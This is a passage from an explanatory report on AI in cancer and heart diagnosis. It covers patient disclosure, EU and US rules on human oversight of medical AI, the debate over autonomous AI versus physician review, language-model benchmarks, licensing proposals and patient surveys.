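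The argument from rights relies on a proposal by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm that patients may refuse AI because they have rational concerns about its effects on society, such as monopolies. Patients can't use this right unless they know AI is involved. Hatherley objects that the right would be far too broad, since patients have rational concerns about many features of healthcare, including how insurers manage it, but have no right to refuse them all. He distinguishes this from a weaker right to refuse a diagnosis made entirely by AI, so his argument doesn't settle what to tell a woman whose mammogram no radiologist will read.

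Materiality matters most in law because it is the test in *Montgomery*. Most women probably care more about the chance of a missed cancer or a false alarm than about whether software contributed to the reading. Some do care about the software, though fewer than one in 100 women opted out of the Grampian study, and others may not have noticed the sign in the waiting room. A screening service can respect their wishes by including a sentence about the AI in the invitation, even if the law does not require it. A woman who was not told would find it hard to win compensation on that ground alone, because she would have to show that she would have refused the AI and so avoided the injury.

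It is harder to say when a doctor must tell a patient that the AI's finding differs from her own. Berz suggests telling the patient as one way to resolve the disagreement, but warns that patients cannot be expected to judge between a doctor and a machine. The doctor can make the choice easier by explaining what the software found, why she disagrees and which test would settle the matter. She should do so when a reasonable patient might choose that test. That would often include a patient with chest pain whose ECG the software has flagged, but not every woman whose flagged mammogram shows only a calcified blood vessel.

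When the software's flag is the reason for a recall, it is simple to tell the patient so. Yvonne Cook's recall letter could have said that software had marked an area and that clinicians had looked at it and wanted to examine it further.

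## Rules on human oversight and the case for AI without a clinician

Regulators and professional bodies try to prevent the injuries that lead to negligence claims by deciding who may read a test, who must watch the software and who can switch it off. Nearly all their rules assume human oversight, meaning that people check, correct and monitor an AI system and have the authority to stop it. Some critics now argue that, for certain tasks, the checking will soon do patients more harm than good.

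### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that an AI medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for the vast majority. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a 2026 amendment means these duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028.

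*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, is mainly about design. Manufacturers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The people overseeing it must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. This last requirement is weak, because a manufacturer could add a sentence about automation bias to the manual without changing what anyone does. Clinicians in the experiments described earlier followed wrong advice even after a warning.

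*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, covers organisations that use the system, called "deployers" in the Act. A hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". On a natural reading, a hospital would breach this duty if it assigned a radiologist to check the software after letting her lose the skill to read scans without it. The hospital must also follow the manufacturer's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend use.

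Hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for breast screening, where an interval cancer may appear two or three years after the mammogram. If a service has deleted its logs by then, it cannot check what the software reported about that mammogram. Screening services should keep logs at least until the next screening round is complete.

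The Act does not clearly require a person to check every output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two people have verified it. It has no such rule for medical devices, where oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A screening service could argue that it may leave low-risk mammograms unread by clinicians as long as people audit the results and can stop the software. But Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to reverse an output "in any particular situation", which they cannot do if nobody sees it. A court could reasonably accept either interpretation.

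The Act does not generally oblige a hospital to tell a woman that software read her mammogram. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in one annex, such as employment and education. Most diagnostic devices come under the Act through medical device law instead.

Hospitals' duties may also shrink before they are due to begin. Taylor Wessing notes that in December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI and giving the AI Act only a limited role.

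### Rules in the United States

In the United States, *§ 900.12 Quality standards*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), allows only licensed physicians with specific training to interpret mammograms. Each examination also needs a written report that includes "the name of the interpreting physician who interpreted the mammogram". A clinic that left some mammograms to software alone would have no physician to name, so the rule effectively prohibits using AI without a physician.

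To keep the right to read mammograms, a physician in the United States must have read at least 960 in the past 24 months. Anyone who has read fewer must read up to 240 under supervision before working alone again. The minimum is low, since 960 mammograms take about 16 hours at the Grampian average of 59 seconds each, although American radiologists may need longer because they normally have no second reader. Examinations count even if the physician saw an AI result first, so a radiologist could meet the minimum for years without reading any mammograms unaided.

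The minimum would become a constraint if software took over much of the reading. If radiologists read only a third of examinations, as under AITIC's AI strategy, an American radiologist who now reads 1,500 in two years would read 500 and no longer qualify. Clinics would have to concentrate the remaining work among fewer radiologists, which might improve their skills but would leave fewer people able to take over if the software failed.

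The same regulation requires each clinic to have a lead interpreting physician responsible for quality assurance, and requires all interpreting physicians at the clinic to take part in an audit of patients' outcomes. Those who carry out quality assurance must have "adequate time to perform these duties". Few of the AI programmes described so far have published how much time they set aside for oversight.

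In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, or patterns and signals from a device that records them, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA therefore still regulates mammography software and AI-ECG. It revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), in January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will now usually not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions for exemption.

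Software that reads scans does not meet those conditions, so the change makes little difference to radiologists. The American College of Radiology (ACR) says the guidance keeps any function that analyses medical images to recommend a diagnosis under FDA oversight. Online services that interpret scans directly for consumers are generally covered too. FDA authorisation allows a hospital to use a product for a stated purpose, but does not specify when a radiologist should follow or overrule the product.

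### What medical bodies expect

In August 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026), a framework that lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians: human connection, clinical judgment, leading changes in practice, responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. Under the framework, physicians should help decide where human oversight remains essential, "intervene when technology fails to serve the needs of individual patients", and preserve the independent expertise that oversight requires.

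The framework is more flexible than the AMA's public statements suggest. It says the aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today", so a radiologist could stop reading some mammograms without abandoning any of the five responsibilities. A stricter policy, which the AMA adopted in June 2026, calls for AI to be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Neither document gives a test for deciding which tasks need a physician.

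The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly says that AI "should complement and not supplant the logic and decision making of physicians" (quoted in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). In the UK, the General Medical Council's duties of competence, audit and working within one's limits apply to doctors whatever tools they use.

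### The tasks that oversight involves

These rules require people to oversee the software but give little detail on what the overseers should do each week. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs before they cause harm. In systemic oversight, someone reviews results across many cases and changes the software or how staff use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In their example, software flags possible bleeding on head scans. The radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the flags, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and safety officers watch for drift, a change in performance as patients, machines or software change.

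The table applies this division to the tasks that matter most in heart and cancer diagnosis.

| Task | Individual clinician | Hospital or screening service |
|---|---|---|
| Checking cases | Reads the assigned cases and records the reason for an override | Decides which cases need a reader and allows enough time |
| Setting thresholds | Advises on the harm of missed disease and false alarms | Chooses the threshold and tests it on local patients |
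| Auditing errors by patient group | Reports errors and takes part in reviews | Collects outcomes and compares groups |
| Watching for drift | Reports unusual outputs | Tracks the share of cases flagged and tests each update |
| Stopping the system | Disregards it for one patient and raises the alarm | Suspends it for everyone and has staff ready to take over |

Only the first task falls mainly on the individual clinician. A radiologist should not choose her own threshold, for example, because a woman's chance of recall would then depend on who was working that day. The hospital is not entirely free to choose either, because the AI Act will require it to follow the manufacturer's instructions.

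Drift shows why a clinician cannot do the institution's part. Suppose the software normally flags 5% of mammograms and a service screens 1,000 women a week. It will flag about 50 a week, and chance variation will usually leave the number between 36 and 64. A jump to 11%, close to the rates at the two London services where the threshold no longer fitted, would produce about 110 flags and be obvious at once. A fall to 4% would produce about 40, which is within the usual weekly range. Over ten weeks, though, the total would be about 400 instead of 500, well below the usual range of about 456 to 544.

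A radiologist who reads 200 of these mammograms a week would see eight flags instead of ten and have no reason to suspect a fault. The service could find the fault simply by counting flags each week, years before the interval cancers showed it. The count would miss a fault in which the software still flagged 5% of women, but the wrong ones, so a service also needs to follow up outcomes.

Comparing patient groups takes far more data. Suppose the software finds 80% of cancers in one group of women and 70% in another. An audit would need about 290 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. If 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer, that means screening about 48,000 women in each group, nearly as many as in the AI arm of MASAI. Most hospitals could not do this alone in a reasonable time, so national programmes or manufacturers would have to pool their results.

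The ability to stop the software also depends on staffing. MASAI's sorting reduced readings by 44%, so a service that used it and then switched it off would need 79% more readings. If the service had cut its staff to match the lower workload, it could not stop the software without delaying women's results. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can leave overseers responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it, as with a stop button in an understaffed service.

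### The argument for AI alone

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla challenge the assumption behind most of these rules in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argue that AI already equals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They add that where AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, having a doctor review its work makes the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to do some of these tasks on its own by 2030.

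Two of the four have a financial interest in this conclusion. Medical Economics reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides online primary care, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but the argument can still be right.

The claim about review follows from the override condition set out earlier. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel applies that condition to an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. The essay's main evidence is the pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. According to Medical Economics, at least 20 of its 106 experiments were in medicine, which means many were in other fields. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone.

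The essay attributes the failure of review to algorithmic aversion, which it describes as strongest among highly trained experts, and to deskilling, although the colonoscopy studies don't establish how much skill clinicians lose. If the essay is right on both points, the most senior radiologists might be poor overseers today, and their successors might be worse because they would have less skill.

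Emanuel and colleagues apply their conclusion to people "in (or on) the loop". Someone in the loop approves each decision, while someone on the loop watches the system and steps in when necessary. Their evidence supports the conclusion only for people in the loop. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments in which a person nearly always made the final decision. Those experiments did not test whether patients do better when someone counts the flags each week, compares patient groups or suspends a faulty update. Even if checking individual cases lowers quality, the other four tasks in the table may raise it.

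The essay makes an exception for radiology. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians, reports that the essay favors collaboration in that field because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. The essay therefore does not recommend having AI read mammograms alone.

That exception may be too broad. Radiology covers everything from broken wrists to rare tumours, while screening mammography is one narrow, repetitive task. The results of Google's system and of ScreenTrustCAD suggest that software may become consistently better at reading screening mammograms long before it does at the rest of radiology. The essay makes no exception for ECGs, although Queen of Hearts does poorly with left bundle branch block. Medical Economics adds that some recent studies found physicians at least as good as AI, including at diagnosing intermittent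 atrial fibrillation.

High sensitivity is also easy to overrate. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), an article that argues against AI doctors, reports a sensitivity of 99.9% for ChestLink, a European-certified system for chest X-rays. Software that flagged every X-ray would reach 100% without reducing anyone's workload. Before leaving cleared X-rays unread, a hospital would need to know how many the software clears and how serious the few missed diseases are.

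The essay compares medicine with chess, where teams of people and computers once outperformed computers alone but no longer did by 2017. It is harder to establish in medicine when people have stopped being useful, for two reasons. Both players in chess see the whole board, whereas mammography software has no information about whether the woman has felt a lump. The result of a chess game is also known the same day, while a missed cancer may take years to appear.

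### Tests of language models

Most of the evidence that AI outperforms doctors at the five tasks comes from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which work mainly with text. Medical Economics and epocrates report these results from the essay.

| Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first in complex cases (ChatGPT o3) | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of these cases |
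| Median score for diagnostic reasoning (GPT-4) | 92% | 76%, with GPT-4 to help them |
| Appropriate treatment in 159 simulated consultations (Google's AMIE) | 90% | 37% |

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, had to choose tests as well as a diagnosis. On 56 difficult cases with a limit of $8,000 each, it found the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, at a 19% lower cost. The physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A doctor facing a rare disease normally consults all three, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference in practice. A study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues (2026) also compared a language model with physicians on diagnostic reasoning.

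These tests provide little evidence of how well a model reads scans. A written case normally describes what the scan showed, so someone has already interpreted it. In screening, the hard part is seeing a small cancer. Each of the diagnostic cases also had a disease to find, whereas more than 99 in 100 women at a screening service have none. A model could therefore do very well on such cases and still raise far too many false alarms among healthy people.

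The tests are more relevant to how doctors combine an ECG with the rest of a patient's information. Prasad argued that Louie Quiros's doctors should have put his symptoms and test results together. A language model with access to the whole record might have done so and suggested an echocardiogram, without detecting anything hidden in the ECG. A trial would have to measure how often a model did this and how many unnecessary scans it caused.

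The GPT-4 result is the most direct support for the claim that doctors make AI worse, but it too applies poorly to imaging. Doctors who consult a chatbot have to decide what to tell it and what to ask, and epocrates describes this exchange as a known point of failure. Some of the 16-point gap may come from doctors asking poor questions rather than rejecting good answers. Mammography software analyses the image automatically, without questions from the doctor.

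Many of the tests used models that developers have since replaced, and current ones would probably score higher. An analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI, but the essay dismisses it because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, but testing newer models on real patients matters more than raising their scores on written cases.

### Replies from physicians

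In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician objects that most of these studies measure the process of care and not its results. Healthcare quality researchers spent decades learning that a hospital can improve its measured processes without making patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure, the trial's main outcome.

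The Kenyan trial tested AI that helped clinicians, so it cannot refute a claim about AI alone. Emanuel could reply that the clinicians kept the model from doing more good. Ranji's broader point still holds and is consistent with MASAI, where higher detection did not clearly reduce interval cancers. The same standard applies to defenders of human review, and hardly anyone has tested whether patients live longer because a doctor checks an accurate system's output.

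The cardiologist Eric Topol, quoted by Southwick, also objected that the claim "remains unproven" without studies in real medical practice. Emanuel agrees that such studies are scarce and attributes this to a lack of rules on liability, regulation and payment. Regulators want evidence before they allow AI to work alone, but researchers cannot fully test it until regulators allow this. AITIC's design partly avoids this problem because people still read every mammogram.

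In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. He is probably right, but the question here is about diagnosis, not treatment. A patient with chest pain also wants a blocked artery recognised on the first ECG, and may care less whether a person or a program does it. Whyte adds that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. If so, letting software read the test would not replace the physician, and his argument leaves room for AI to read mammograms without a clinician.

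Robert Wachter, a physician, predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors with AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors quote this view to reject it. Trials could settle which provides better care, but the prediction also raises a question of fairness. If hospitals introduce AI alone to save money before anyone knows whether it is as good as doctors with AI, poorer patients will probably be the first to get it.

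Mitchell Katz runs New York's public hospitals, which AuntMinnie's *ARRS* calls the country's largest public safety-net system. In Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, Katz says he would replace "a great deal" of radiologists with AI in some circumstances once the rules allowed it, which would save money. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health services, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful.

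Not every physician rejects the essay. Prasad thinks it entirely possible that AI will make many decisions better than most doctors, and that a doctor's help will make its decisions worse. The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar has argued for separating the roles of AI and radiologists instead of having both work on the same case. He told the RSNA, "We're not there yet." MASAI tested a limited version of this separation.

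### Licensing an autonomous system

Wachter and Emanuel disagree about the quality of AI-only care, but in May 2026 they and Bergman proposed requiring a licence for AI that works without a clinician. Axios reports that the FDA issued a discussion paper in August on a related idea, assessing devices based on generative AI in much the same way as physicians. Axios also reports that autonomous AI care is poised to begin in Utah with little regulation.

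The comparison with doctors is useful in some ways. A licence to read screening mammograms could begin with a test on cases that the developer had never seen and that had been followed up for long enough to count interval cancers. It could then require a probation period in which people read the same mammograms, as they did in AITIC. The licence could also limit the software's scope, for example by requiring an AI-ECG with the known weakness of Queen of Hearts to pass every tracing with left bundle branch block to a doctor. The manufacturer could also have to produce new evidence regularly to keep the licence, an idea suggested by the American rule on 960 examinations.

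The comparison fails where software differs from people. A doctor who passes an examination on ordinary tracings will usually know when to ask for help with a strange one, but software may give a confident answer anyway. A fault in widely used software can affect every hospital that installs it, whereas a careless doctor harms her own patients. An update can also change how a licensed system behaves. Transpara's scores changed noticeably between versions, and an update could make a system less accurate, so each significant update should need at least a short new test.

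A licence also works partly because doctors fear losing it. That threat can't deter software, so the penalty has to fall on the company that sells it, through compensation, lost sales or both. As epocrates points out, American payment rules have no category for care without a clinician, and liability rules assume a supervising human. If a hospital replaced its radiologists with AI before those rules changed, an injured patient might struggle to find out who was responsible.

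### What patients and physicians want

Even a licensed system would need patients to accept it. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 men with localised prostate cancer at a Belgian university hospital. The survey asked about software that combines blood tests, medical history and MRI to help decide whether a man needs a biopsy. About 71% agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45% wanted to use it in their own care. Another 45% were uncertain and 10% said no.

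With so few patients, the true share who would accept AI at a similar hospital could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 59%. Nearly half of those who opened the questionnaire never finished it, and the men who did may have had stronger opinions. They already had a diagnosis, so healthy people invited for screening might answer differently. Half the men hesitated over the tool the survey described, which would support doctors, so more would probably hesitate over AI alone.

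Among the 28 men who were uncertain or unwilling, 52% were highly concerned about losing human contact and 48% about who would answer for mistakes. The researchers then interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians. Patients consistently wanted a physician to be responsible, and participants found errors by AI less acceptable than errors by doctors. Emanuel concedes to Southwick that people forgive a death caused by a person more readily than one caused by a machine. A service that used AI without a clinician could therefore lose public trust after a single well-publicised mistake, even if it reduced deaths.

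The physicians had a more technical worry, which one radiologist expressed as "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Patients hoped AI would help most in complex cases, and physicians hoped it would help where the diagnosis was unclear, but physicians trusted it least in these cases. The evidence on dividing work between software and clinicians suggests nearly the opposite use, in which software handles the clear cases and clinicians concentrate on the uncertain ones. Services would have to explain this to patients, who may otherwise assume that a hospital uses AI because their case is difficult.

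EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports on a survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors, in which 99% said physicians should have the final say over AI-assisted recommendations and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. Doctors know the work best, but they also have jobs and status to protect, just as the Khoslas have investments. The survey shows that hospitals would meet resistance if they introduced AI without a clinician, but it doesn't show that patients would be worse off.

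One Belgian patient said of responsibility for AI, "There has to be a physician behind it." A radiologist who reads every image would meet that demand. A named doctor who answers for the whole service, explains results to patients who ask and can switch the software off might also meet it. The published results do not show which of these the patients had in mind.
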